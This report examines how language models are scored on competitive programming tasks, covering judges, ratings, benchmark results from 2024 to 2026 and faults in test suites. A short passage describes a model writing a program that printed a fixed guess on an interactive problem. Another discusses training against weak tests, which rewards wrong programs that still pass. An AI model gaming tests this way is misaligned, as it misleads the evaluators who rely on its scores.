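# Measuring step changes in language model capability on hard algorithmic programming tasks

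## What is a hard algorithmic programming task, and how is a model scored on one?

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve exactly stated problems, and software grades each program by running it. Researchers now give the same problems to language models, which learn from large bodies of text and can write code on request. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the problems are attractive for this purpose because they are mathematically rigorous and a machine can mark every answer pass or fail. Scores have risen fast, and developers sometimes call a new model a "step change" over the one before. Whether a rise in score justifies that term depends on what the problems require and how the scoring works.

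### One small problem

In "Distinct Numbers", a problem from the practice archive CSES, the program reads a list of whole numbers and prints how many different values it contains. For the list 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, the answer is 2. The problem statement limits the list to 200,000 numbers, each between 1 and a billion, and the program to one second and 512 megabytes of memory. Contestants see the example but not the inputs on which the grading software will run their programs.

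The most direct program compares each number with all the others to see whether the value has already come up. This is correct but far too slow. At full size it makes 200,000 × 200,000 comparisons, which is 40 billion (or 20 billion if it compares each pair only once). According to *Time complexity*, a chapter of the *Competitive Programmer's Handbook*, a modern computer performs some hundreds of millions of operations a second, so the program would take about a minute or more. In *CSES - Distinct Numbers*, Wang and Liu sort the list first, so that equal values are next to each other, and then count the places where a number differs from the one before it. Sorting takes roughly n log₂ n steps, about 3.5 million here, and the counting pass adds another 200,000, so the program takes a few hundredths of a second.

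These estimates are rough. The handbook chapter gives timings for a different problem, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. A method with two nested loops took 5.3 seconds on 100,000 numbers, which is nearly a billion very simple steps a second and faster than the rule of thumb. Even at that speed, 20 billion comparisons take about 20 seconds. The difficulty lies in the algorithm, because sorting makes the program several thousand times faster, while tidier code or a faster machine might make it five or ten times faster.

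Experienced contestants also use the limits to work out which method to try. The handbook suggests that, with a one-second limit, a program can probably try every subset of a list of up to 20 items or run two nested loops over 5,000 items, but a million items probably require sorting or a single pass. If CSES cut the list in "Distinct Numbers" to 5,000 numbers, the direct program would make 25 million comparisons and pass easily. Even when the list is full size, the direct program is useful as a brute-force solution, meaning a simple, slow program that is easy to trust and can be used to check a fast one on small inputs.

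### What makes a problem hard

"Distinct Numbers" is a beginner's exercise because every common programming language has a built-in sorting routine. A hard problem has the same format, but the contestant has to find the fast method.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Group Projects", a problem from the contest site Codeforces. The input is a list of up to 200 numbers, none above 500, and a bound t of at most 1,000. The program has two seconds to count the ways to split the list into groups so that the groups' spreads (largest member minus smallest) add up to no more than t. A standard technique, dynamic programming, builds the answer from a table of answers to smaller cases. The program goes through the numbers in sorted order and records how many groups are still open and the total of the spreads so far. A naive version subtracts each group's smallest member from that total and later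 adds its largest, so the total can reach 100,000, the largest possible sum of the list, in either direction. The table then needs at least 200 × 200 × 100,000, or 4 billion, entries.

The program can do less work if it treats each spread as a sum of gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. Because gaps are never negative, the running total never decreases, so the program can discard any case that has passed t. This cuts the work to about 200 × 200 × 1,000, or 40 million steps. A contestant who sets up the table correctly but misses this observation will write a program that gives the right answers but fails because it is too slow.

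In other problems, the shortcut is harder to see from the statement. In "Colouring Game", another of their Codeforces examples, two players repaint a row of up to 500,000 cells, and the program must name the winner within a second. The textbook calculation of who wins takes time proportional to the square of the row's length. Contestants instead run it on short rows, notice that the values repeat every 34 cells from a length of about 100, and use this pattern to write a program that fits in twenty lines.

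### How a judge reaches its verdict

An online judge is a system that compiles a submitted program, runs it on hidden inputs under time and memory limits, and returns a verdict. The test suite consists of the inputs and either the expected outputs or a program that checks outputs, which is necessary when many different answers are correct. Kattis explains in *How judging is done* that its judge restarts the program for each test, applies the time limit to each test separately, and stops at the first error.

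Verdicts have similar names everywhere. "Accepted" means the program gave correct answers within the limits. "Wrong answer" means it finished but printed something incorrect, "time limit exceeded" means it ran too long, and "runtime error" means it crashed. Some contests, such as the 2026 Baltic Olympiad in Informatics (BOI), count excessive memory use as a runtime error, while others have a separate verdict for it.

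A verdict gives less information than its name suggests. According to Kattis's *List of possible judgements*, when a program hits the time limit, the judge kills it without inspecting its output and cannot distinguish an endless loop from a program that was slightly too slow. "Time limit exceeded" therefore doesn't show whether the answers would have been right. "Accepted" covers only the inputs in the test suite, and Kattis concedes that exposing a bad solution sometimes takes a very carefully crafted test. A wrong or too slow program that passes the tests is a false positive, and a correct program that fails them is a false negative.

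Codeforces contestants can earn points by finding false positives during the contest. Under the default rules that the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, posted in its early years, the judge runs only a small set of "pretests" while the contest is under way. A contestant who has locked in a solution may then read rivals' programs and propose an input that breaks one of them. A successful attempt earns 100 points, and a failed one loses 50. The full test suite runs after the contest ends.

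Time and memory limits can also differ between sites for the same problem. Codeforces' copy of *Distinct Numbers* allows two seconds and half as much memory as CSES, which allows one second. A program that takes 1.5 seconds would therefore meet the time limit on Codeforces but not on CSES.

### The contests

**Codeforces** holds frequent online contests, called rounds, and keeps the problems in a public archive. Under Mirzayanov's default rules, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, and each problem's point value falls every minute until the contestant solves it.

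**The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)** is a yearly competition for individuals from more than eighty countries, according to its journal, *Olympiads in Informatics* (2026). Under the IOI rules for 2026, contestants get three tasks and five hours on each of two days, and may submit up to 50 programs per task. The organisers set generous limits on a program's running time, for example double what the expected solution needs.

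An IOI task is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks. These are parts of the problem with easier limits. If "Distinct Numbers" were an IOI task, one subtask might cap the list at 5,000 numbers, and the brute-force solution would earn the points for that subtask. The score for a subtask is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, so failing a single test can reduce it to zero. A contestant's score for the task is the sum of their best results on each subtask across all submissions. If one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70.

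Partial credit changes how large an improvement looks. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scored models on 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads, using the official tests and subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 67% of the points and fully solved 63% of the tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 earned 25% and solved 18%. GPT-5 did 2.7 times as well as GPT-4.1 when measured by points and 3.4 times as well when measured by full solutions.

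**The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC)** is for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours. Recent finals have had ten or more problems. Under the ICPC rules for the 2026 World Finals, teams get no partial credit. They rank by the number of problems solved, then by total time, which includes 20 penalty minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem the team eventually solves.

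**AtCoder**, a Japanese site, runs two kinds of contest. Its algorithm contests resemble Codeforces rounds and have exact answers. Its heuristic contests, according to AtCoder, ask for better solutions to problems whose optimum is hard to find, and entrants' scores rise with the quality of their solutions. Heuristic contests of more than a week alternate with contests of less than a day, according to the 2023 announcement of Heuristic Contest 024. Under the rules of Heuristic Contest 025, the ranking during the contest is provisional, and the final ranking uses a larger set of inputs that played no part in the contest, which is the usual protection against tuning to known inputs.

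### Ratings and pass@k

A rating estimates a contestant's strength from contest results. When Codeforces introduced ratings in 2010, Mirzayanov explained that two contestants' ratings give the probability that one will finish above the other, much as in the Elo system used in chess. Mirzayanov later rated problems on the same scale. A contestant has about a 0.5 chance of solving a problem with the same rating during a typical round. The chance is about 0.75 if the problem is rated 200 points lower than the contestant, and 0.9 if it is rated 400 points lower.

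This scale gives "hard" a definite meaning. Zheng and colleagues label problems rated up to 2000 easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 medium, and those above 3000 hard. They estimate that more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones. Errors in the ratings carry over to the labels. One user who replied to Mirzayanov's post complained that a problem rated 2500 belonged near 1500, and said its rating was too high because contestants had not bothered to read its long statement.

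Models do not usually enter live rounds, so evaluators recreate contest conditions. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI ran its models on past Codeforces rounds with the full test suites and suitable time and memory limits, then calculated ratings from the results.

The other common measure, pass@k, is the chance that a judge accepts at least one of k attempts at a task. Unlike a rating, it doesn't require human competitors. Evaluators generally average it over many tasks. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, its pass@1 on that task is 0.2, but its pass@10 is about 0.89 if the attempts are independent. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without k. Zou and colleagues, for instance, drew eight programs per problem from each model and kept the one with the highest score, which is more generous than allowing a single attempt but stricter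 than allowing 50, as the IOI does.

### What people mean by a step change

People use the term "step change" widely and loosely. In March 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Claude Mythos, a model then in testing, was "a step change" in performance. A FutureSearch forecasting question defines the term as leading on more than half of the major benchmarks for at least four weeks, but a model could meet that definition with very small leads. A more useful definition is a rise in measured ability that is large for the time it took.

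People often think of a hard task as one that earlier models could not do and a current model can. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, in which testers said that tasks "near-impossible" for a model released weeks earlier were now within reach. Steady progress can produce such reports too. Suppose a problem is rated 2400 and successive models gain 100 rating points a month. A model rated 2000 solves the problem about one time in ten, a model rated 2400 half the time, and a model rated 2800 about nine times in ten. Anyone who tries each new model once will probably record a run of failures and then successes, and can name the month in which the problem was first solved, even though the models improved at a steady rate. A first success is therefore a reason to look for a step change, but it does not establish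 one.

A jump in level occurs when a new model performs well above the earlier trend. Progress may then continue at its old pace from the higher starting point. A faster rate of progress is a steeper trend, which can begin without a jump and takes several releases to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and a faster rate on three of the four capability measures it studied. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, started from a higher level than their predecessors and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure.

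An apparent step change of either kind may have a more mundane explanation. The test suite may be weak, so that the new model's wrong or slow programs pass. The timing may be faulty. In one heuristic contest, AtCoder found that some programs ran slightly slower in the final test than in the provisional one and exceeded the time limit, so it had to judge them again. The newer model may have seen the problem or its solution in its training data (contamination). It may have had more attempts or a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code, and generates and selects attempts. One OpenAI system scored 213 points on the 2024 IOI tasks with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. With few tasks, chance alone can change a score substantially, and choosing tasks because the old model failed them creates part of the measured gain. Finally, ordinary progress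 may have happened to arrive all at once. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers this possibility for Mythos, whose results on long coding tasks were ahead of trend: the result might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on a broader index, or an unusually large increase in training compute might have brought later gains forward.

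## Which tasks did models fail in 2024 and 2025 and solve by 2026?

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, answers without a long chain of thought. OpenAI estimated its Codeforces rating at 808, the 11th percentile of the site's contestants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, an OpenAI paper from February 2025, reports ratings for three reasoning models on the same scale, with o1-preview at 1258 (62nd percentile), o1 at 1673 (89th), and an early version of o3 at 2724 (99.8th). The early o3 rated about 1,900 points above GPT-4o, which had come out less than a year earlier.

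### How OpenAI simulated the contests

None of these models competed live. OpenAI tested them on 12 rounds for strong contestants, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the cut-off for o3's training data. It left out one round because it included an interactive problem, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's program. It submitted some solutions to the real contest site to check its own grader.

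o3 could make ten submissions per problem against the full tests. Human contestants see only the pretest results during a round, so o3 had slightly better feedback. OpenAI considers the difference small, because pretests in these rounds are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many tries. Scoring speed fairly was harder, since a model can work on every problem at once. For each problem that o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI then calculated o3's place in each round and found the rating that best fit those places. The same method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

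o3's rating comes from writing 1,162 solutions to each problem and submitting the ones a learned scoring function chose. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 were correct, yet the first submission passed. Selection had also helped o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on code. Filtering out programs that failed the public examples raised its rating from 1807 to 2092, and OpenAI's full selection procedure raised it to 2214.

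In early 2025, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems in OpenAI's problem-by-problem table, but only 3 of the 22 rated above 3000. The table rates the final problems of two rounds at 1900 and 2000, and all 1,162 of o3's attempts at each were wrong. Those ratings are implausibly low for final problems, so o3 probably solved 3 of 24 problems above 3000. Problems that were harder for humans were not always harder for o3. It got more than half of its attempts right at one problem rated 2900, but only one attempt right at another rated 2000. There is no such table for GPT-4o or o1, so the models' ratings show how much they improved but not which problems o1 failed and o3 solved.

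### LiveCodeBench Pro

Four months later, Zheng and colleagues published a much less favourable assessment. Their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, had 584 problems by late April 2025, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and their qualifying contests. The team collected problems while the contests were running, before any solutions were online. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by technique and by whether it mainly requires knowledge, step-by-step logic or a single insight. Each model received the problem statement and had to write a C++ program without running any code.

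The best model, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini-high at its highest effort setting, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% and 25.4%, and GPT-4o solved 9.9% and 0%. All 20 entries in the table scored 0% on the hard problems, which are rated above 3000. The easy and medium percentages are all whole multiples of 1/71, so they appear to come from 71 problems in each tier, far fewer than the 584 in the collection.

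Zheng and colleagues also converted results into ratings. They assumed that a contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

and looked for the r that best fitted the model's passes and failures, starting from a prior guess about its rating. For o4-mini-high the answer was 2116. According to the formula, a contestant with that rating has about one chance in 290 of solving a problem rated 3100, so 0% was the score to expect. A model rated 1400 would almost certainly get 0% too. The hard tier could not separate the models of 2025 from one another, and a model could improve a great deal before its score there moved at all.

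This also explains most of the discrepancy between the 0% and o3's three hard problems. Averaged over all 1,162 attempts, o3's chance of solving one of OpenAI's 22 hard problems with a single program was a little over 1%. It solved the three by writing many programs and choosing well among them. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal to run code, about 600 points above what Zheng and colleagues measured for o4-mini-high. When they gave o4-mini at medium effort ten attempts per problem, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334, but its score on the hard tier stayed at zero. They suspect that tools account for most of the remaining gap.

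To find out why models failed, the medallists read 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, and 125 from humans with similar ratings. o3-mini made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in implementing it. Its programs seldom crashed, and only the humans made mistakes in setting initial values or formatting output. But o3-mini's programs gave a wrong answer on the example in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' programs. A human would usually catch that error by running the program, which o3-mini could not do.

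Models did especially badly on interactive problems. On one from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, the related model o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether the hidden answer was in its input and printed a fixed guess if it was not. Most models also rated below 1500 on game theory and on greedy problems, which require finding a simple rule for making each choice and seeing why it works. Overall, models of early 2025 could write down a known method accurately but often failed to find an unfamiliar one.

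### Later scores on the hard tier

By March 2026, hard-tier scores had risen only slightly above zero. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists results for 15 models on two later sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, one from January to April 2025 and one from April to July 2025. The figures are single-attempt scores, averaged over eight attempts for Nvidia's own model.

| Model | Medium, Jan–Apr 2025 | Hard, Jan–Apr 2025 | Medium, Apr–Jul 2025 | Hard, Apr–Jul 2025 |
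|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 75.0% | 5.9% | 59.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0% | 5.9% | 45.6% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | 51.7% | 0% | 29.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 48.1% | 0% | 43.1% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 45.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, running code | 45.2% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high) | 41.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | 0% |

The other eight models scored 0% on both hard sets.

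These percentages represent very few problems. The two sets have 166 and 167 problems, and the scores are consistent with 17 hard problems in the first and 13 in the second. If so, GPT-5.2 solved one of 17 (5.9%) in the first set and three of 13 (23.1%) in the second, while Gemini 3 Pro solved one in each. GPT-OSS-120B's 0.7% corresponds to one correct program in 136 attempts.

GPT-5.2 gained more on medium problems than on hard ones. By the same arithmetic, o4-mini solved 31 of 60 medium problems in the first set and 17 of 57 in the second, while GPT-5.2 solved 45 and 34. Across both sets, that is a net gain of 31 medium problems, compared with four hard ones. Medium problems are too hard for most human contestants, though very good ones could already solve them.

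All of these scores predate mid-2026 models, such as GPT-5.6, so they don't measure how those models perform on the hard tier.

The same Nvidia table includes Codeforces ratings from a simulation of 40 rounds held in the first seven months of 2025. Simulated ratings are comparable only when the same team ran the same simulation. For example, o4-mini has published ratings of 2719, 2266 and 2116 from three sets of conditions, and the 2266 is from Nvidia's simulation. GPT-5.2's rating of 2590 in that simulation is lower than the 2724 that OpenAI gave an early o3 a year before, but the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

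### LiveOIBench and human olympiad contestants

Zou and colleagues compared 34 models with human contestants on LiveOIBench, whose problems come from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 and average about 60 tests each. The organisers published the contestants' results, so the team could work out where each model would have placed.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beat 82% of the human contestants on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 72%, o3-mini at high effort 64%, and GPT-4.1, which does not use a long chain of thought, 36%. The benchmark awards gold for a place in the top 10% of humans and bronze for the top half. GPT-5 would have won gold in 36 of the 72 contests and a medal in 64. GPT-5 was still the best of the 34 models when Zou and colleagues presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, so the results don't cover models released after 2025.

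Subtasks affect models' rankings as well as their scores. At its standard setting, the open model GPT-OSS-120B fully solved 48% of problems, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it beat only 60% of humans, while Gemini beat 72%. Gemini earned more points overall, including partial credit on problems it did not finish.

GPT-5's weaker topics on LiveOIBench may simply be the ones with harder problems, because the benchmark reports the share solved without adjusting for difficulty. These topics included trees (38% solved), dynamic programming (47%) and segment trees (56%), which are data structures for answering repeated questions about stretches of a list. LiveCodeBench Pro lists dynamic programming and segment trees among the best topics for o4-mini-high. The results probably differ because these topics tend to have hard problems. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high solved 75% of the "two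 pointers" problems, which involve scanning a list from two positions, and only 37% of the segment tree problems. But the segment tree problems had an average difficulty rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for two pointers. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating was 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

### IOI 2025

Some AI systems have also attempted new problems under contest conditions at the IOI. In 2025, an OpenAI system ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The company's 2024 entry, o1-ioi, had placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. OpenAI had built o1-ioi for the IOI but said that it had not trained the 2025 system specifically for the contest. In 2026, an Nvidia system outscored every human, with 535.4 points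 out of 600 against 498.27 for the best contestant, as Ginsburg (2026) reported in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

### ICPC World Finals 2025

The ICPC finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams and 12 problems. The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to CPHOF, a site that archives contest results. The next two teams solved 10 each.

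OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. It had the same PDF and the same five hours as the students, and an official judge graded its programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) describes the system as a combination of GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model. Both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model selected which to submit. GPT-5 supplied the accepted answers to 11 problems, on the first try according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025). The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem in nine submissions. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run their code but had no internet access.

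Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second, ahead of the best human team with 10 problems, which had 1,116. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran it in a terminal, and revised it based on all the attempts so far.

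One of the ten problems Gemini solved was Problem C, which no student team solved. It concerns a network of ducts that carry liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to find the setting that fills every reservoir as soon as possible. Because ducts can be partly open, there are infinitely many settings and a program cannot try them all. Gemini gave each reservoir a weight for how much to favour it. Once the weights are fixed, dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then turns the original problem into a search for the weights under which the best setting does worst. A graph of that value against the weights is bowl-shaped, so the program can close in on the lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range. Gemini had an accepted program within half an hour.

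The ICPC confirmed that the programs Google submitted were complete and accepted. It did not examine the system or model that produced them, so the description of how Gemini worked comes from Google.

No comparable result from the 2026 World Finals appears to be public.

### AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final

AtCoder's World Tour Finals bring twelve of the strongest competitive programmers to Japan for each division. In 2025 OpenAI entered only the heuristic division, where it came second. Its models were then not good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

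OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems within the seven-hour limit at a 2026 exhibition match that OpenAI sponsored. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human, who competes as tourist, scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or problem E.

The system quickly solved problems A, B and C. None of the twelve human contestants solved C. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human had yet solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI in the 2025 heuristic final, followed the match online. He observed that in earlier contests the AI either found a solution quickly or not at all, but this time it succeeded after hours of failed attempts.

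Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the livestream that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. According to The Decoder, he described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 that had no internet access and used a small harness to apply more computing power during the contest.

### Retried tasks, new tasks and single events

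The cleanest comparisons come from giving different models the same problems. OpenAI did this with its Codeforces rounds, and Nvidia with the two sets from LiveCodeBench Pro. On the 2024 IOI tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored about 396 points and o1-ioi scored 213, both with 50 submissions per task. Retries of the 2025 ICPC problems show that results can spread quickly to smaller models. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, had solved 10 of the 12. It was allowed up to 1,000 programs per problem, far more attempts than any student team, though it solved eight of the ten within 100 submissions.

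Retrying the same problems with a newer model holds difficulty fixed, but the newer model may have trained on data from after the contest. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, five months after the most recent problem in Nvidia's comparison, and by then contestants had been posting and discussing solutions for some time.

New problems of the same kind largely avoid that risk. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports a test on the ICPC World Finals and four regional ICPC contests in China, all held between September and November 2025. With up to eight attempts at each problem and no tools, Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems, more than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. That was enough for a gold medal in all five contests. The IOI results from 2024 to 2026 also largely avoid the risk, since the contest has new tasks each year.

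The difficulty of new problems can change from one contest to the next. In Zheng and colleagues' data, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over successive contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points, although the models stayed the same. One explanation they offer is that problem-setters had begun to choose tasks that models do badly on, to discourage contestants from using models to cheat. If so, the improvement between a model from early 2025 and one from 2026 is larger than the difference between their scores on new contests.

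The ICPC and AtCoder finals are single events, with 12 and five problems respectively. They are the most striking successes in the record, but they provide the least information about how earlier models would have done. For AtCoder, the only baseline is Minaiev's remark on a livestream that OpenAI could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. He was well placed to know, but he was describing his employer's product. Running OpenAI's models from the start of 2026 on the same five problems, with the same harness and seven-hour limit, would test his claim directly.

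## Does passing the tests mean that the program is correct?

The previous section counted a program as a success if a judge accepted it. Even "Distinct Numbers" allows far more inputs than any test suite could hold, so some accepted programs are wrong. Some rejected programs are correct, usually because the tests contain mistakes. Researchers have measured both kinds of error and found rates from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending on the test suite. Error rates near the upper end can hide a real step change or help produce a false one.

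### How a wrong program passes

The simplest reason a wrong program passes is that the tests miss an edge case. Values in "Distinct Numbers" go up to a billion. A program that marks each value in a table with a million slots works on small values but fails on values too large for the table, so it passes a test suite that contains only small ones.

Random inputs can fail to test even the main point of a problem. Suppose an evaluator tests "Distinct Numbers" on lists of 1,000 random numbers between one and a billion. The chance that such a list contains a repeated value is about one in 2,000. A program that ignores the values and prints the length of the list will pass nearly every test.

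Slow programs are harder to catch, because the input has to be both large and the right shape. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a program is given a tree, which is a network that branches out from a single root, and must add up the distances from every node to the root. The naive method walks the whole path from each node. In a random tree the paths are short, so with 200,000 nodes the program takes a few million steps. If the tree is one long chain, it takes about 20 billion. The naive program would therefore pass a test suite of random trees, however large the trees were.

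Professional problem-setters miss such inputs too. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that earned full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). After solving the main problem, the program took each group of cows with identical strategies and ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. With 200 groups of 1,000 cows, the loop repeats 200 million times, which is fast enough. An AI agent called Arbiter put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop had to repeat 40 billion times and the program exceeded the time limit. Arbiter also found an input on which another full-marks USACO program gave a wrong answer. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports accepted but faulty programs on AtCoder. The agents that exposed them had seen only the problem statement and one correct solution.

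Smaller test suites accept more wrong programs. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 232 problems from the ICPC and China's National Olympiad in Informatics, with the organisers' own tests, about 32 per problem. Every model's score fell as the number of tests increased, including that of o4-mini, whose 46% in C++ was the paper's best single-attempt result. Adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, because a program that passes all the tests also passes any selection of them. The lower scores therefore show that every model had written wrong programs that a smaller suite accepted.

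### How a correct program fails

Many false negatives come from invalid inputs. CodeContests, a dataset that Google DeepMind released in 2022, includes many tests made by automatically altering existing inputs. If a problem statement specifies a network without cycles, an altered input may contain one. That input has no right answer, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense when given it. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests against the rules in the problem statements and found that only 67% were valid. Human problem setters occasionally make the same mistake. For example, one problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

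Other correct programs fail because the suite stores only one expected output when several are correct. For example, a problem might ask for any valid order for a set of jobs, where some jobs must come before others. Ten jobs can have up to 3.6 million valid orders, and a judge that compares the output with one stored order will reject every other valid order. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer.

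Together these faults spoiled a large part of CodeContests. *CodeContests+* examined 10,166 problems and found that on more than 4,000 of them, the old tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. No model, however good, could do well on those problems. A time limit that is too tight for the evaluator's machine can also make correct programs fail.

### What the errors do to a score

The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and the false negative rate is the share of correct programs that they reject. If the true score is the share of programs that are really correct, then

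measured score = true score × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true score) × false positive rate

The first term counts the correct programs that pass, and the second counts the wrong ones that slip through.

If a test suite has no false negatives and a false positive rate of 5%, a model with a true score of 1% gets a measured score of 1% plus 5% of the remaining 99%, or about 6%. A model with a true score of 10% gets 14.5%. The second model's true score is ten times the first's, but its measured score is only about two and a half times as high.

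In percentage points the distortion is much smaller, since a true gain of 9 points reads as 8.55. Subtracting one model's score from the other's gives the general rule:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

So if both error rates are the same for the two models, faulty tests shrink the gain in points and cannot create one.

Scores can mislead when wrong programs from one model pass more often than those from another. Suppose developers train a new model against weak tests, and its wrong programs pass 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the old model. If the true score stays at 5%, the measured score still rises from about 10% to 24%. This could happen without any deliberate attack on the grader. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded when its programs pass a test suite. If that suite doesn't catch slow programs, the model is rewarded for writing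 them, and an evaluation suite with the same gap will accept them too.

He et al. provide some evidence of how weak tests affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 problems, once with their own tests and once with those of TACO, an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. They then evaluated it on 105 other problems. With their own tests, pass@1 rose from 38.5% to 39.4% and pass@10 from 56.2% to 64.8%. With TACO's tests, pass@1 fell to 37.0% and pass@10 rose only to 57.1%. Weak tests evidently made training less effective, although the differences in pass@1 are small for 105 problems. The experiment did not measure whether the model's wrong programs had become more likely to pass the tests, so the jump from 5% to 20% remains hypothetical.

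False positives distort results most on hard tasks, where true scores are low and people look for first successes. With a 5% false positive rate, five out of six accepted programs are wrong if the true score is 1%, but only one in 21 is wrong if the true score is 50%. He and colleagues' data show this pattern for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another small model. Among its programs that passed TACO's tests, 96% were correct on the easiest problems and 18% on the hardest.

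Extra attempts raise the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. If ten wrong programs each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model's wrong programs for the same problem often share a mistake.

GPT-5.2 passed the tests on four of the 30 or so hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in Nvidia's table. If the tests accepted 5% of wrong programs, a model that wrote no correct programs would still get one or two of the 30 accepted on average, so four would not be very impressive. But 11 of the 15 models in the table scored zero. The tests therefore rejected at least 330 wrong programs without a false positive, which would be unlikely if the false positive rate were above 1%. Many of those programs may have been so crude that even weak tests would reject them. Even so, the zeros make it unlikely that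 weak tests explain GPT-5.2's result.

### How researchers build better suites

Newer suites are built in similar steps, most of which language models carry out. For *CodeContests+*, a model reads the problem statement, lists the rules for the input and anticipates mistakes that contestants might make. It then writes a generator, a program that produces inputs of a requested size and type, along with about 20 commands for running it. A short generator can create inputs that are too large for the model to write out itself, such as a network with a million nodes.

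The HardTests dataset (He et al.) combines several kinds of test input. A model writes ten small inputs directly, and random generators add larger ones. If the answers fall into categories such as yes and no, each category gets its own generator, because random inputs might all have the same answer. The model also describes some flawed programs and writes generators for inputs meant to make them fail. On the hardest problems, only 47% of the GPT-4o programs that passed the tests with small inputs were correct. Adding the random and category-based inputs raised this to 77%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs raised it to 82%.

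The next step is a validator, a program that checks each input against the rules in the statement. When the *CodeContests+* validator finds an illegal input, it reports the broken rule, and the model corrects its generator. The validator may itself be faulty. Running it on the sample inputs from the statement will show if it is too strict, but not if it overlooks a rule. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a model write 10 valid inputs, 30 inputs that narrowly break a rule, and three candidate validators. It keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly.

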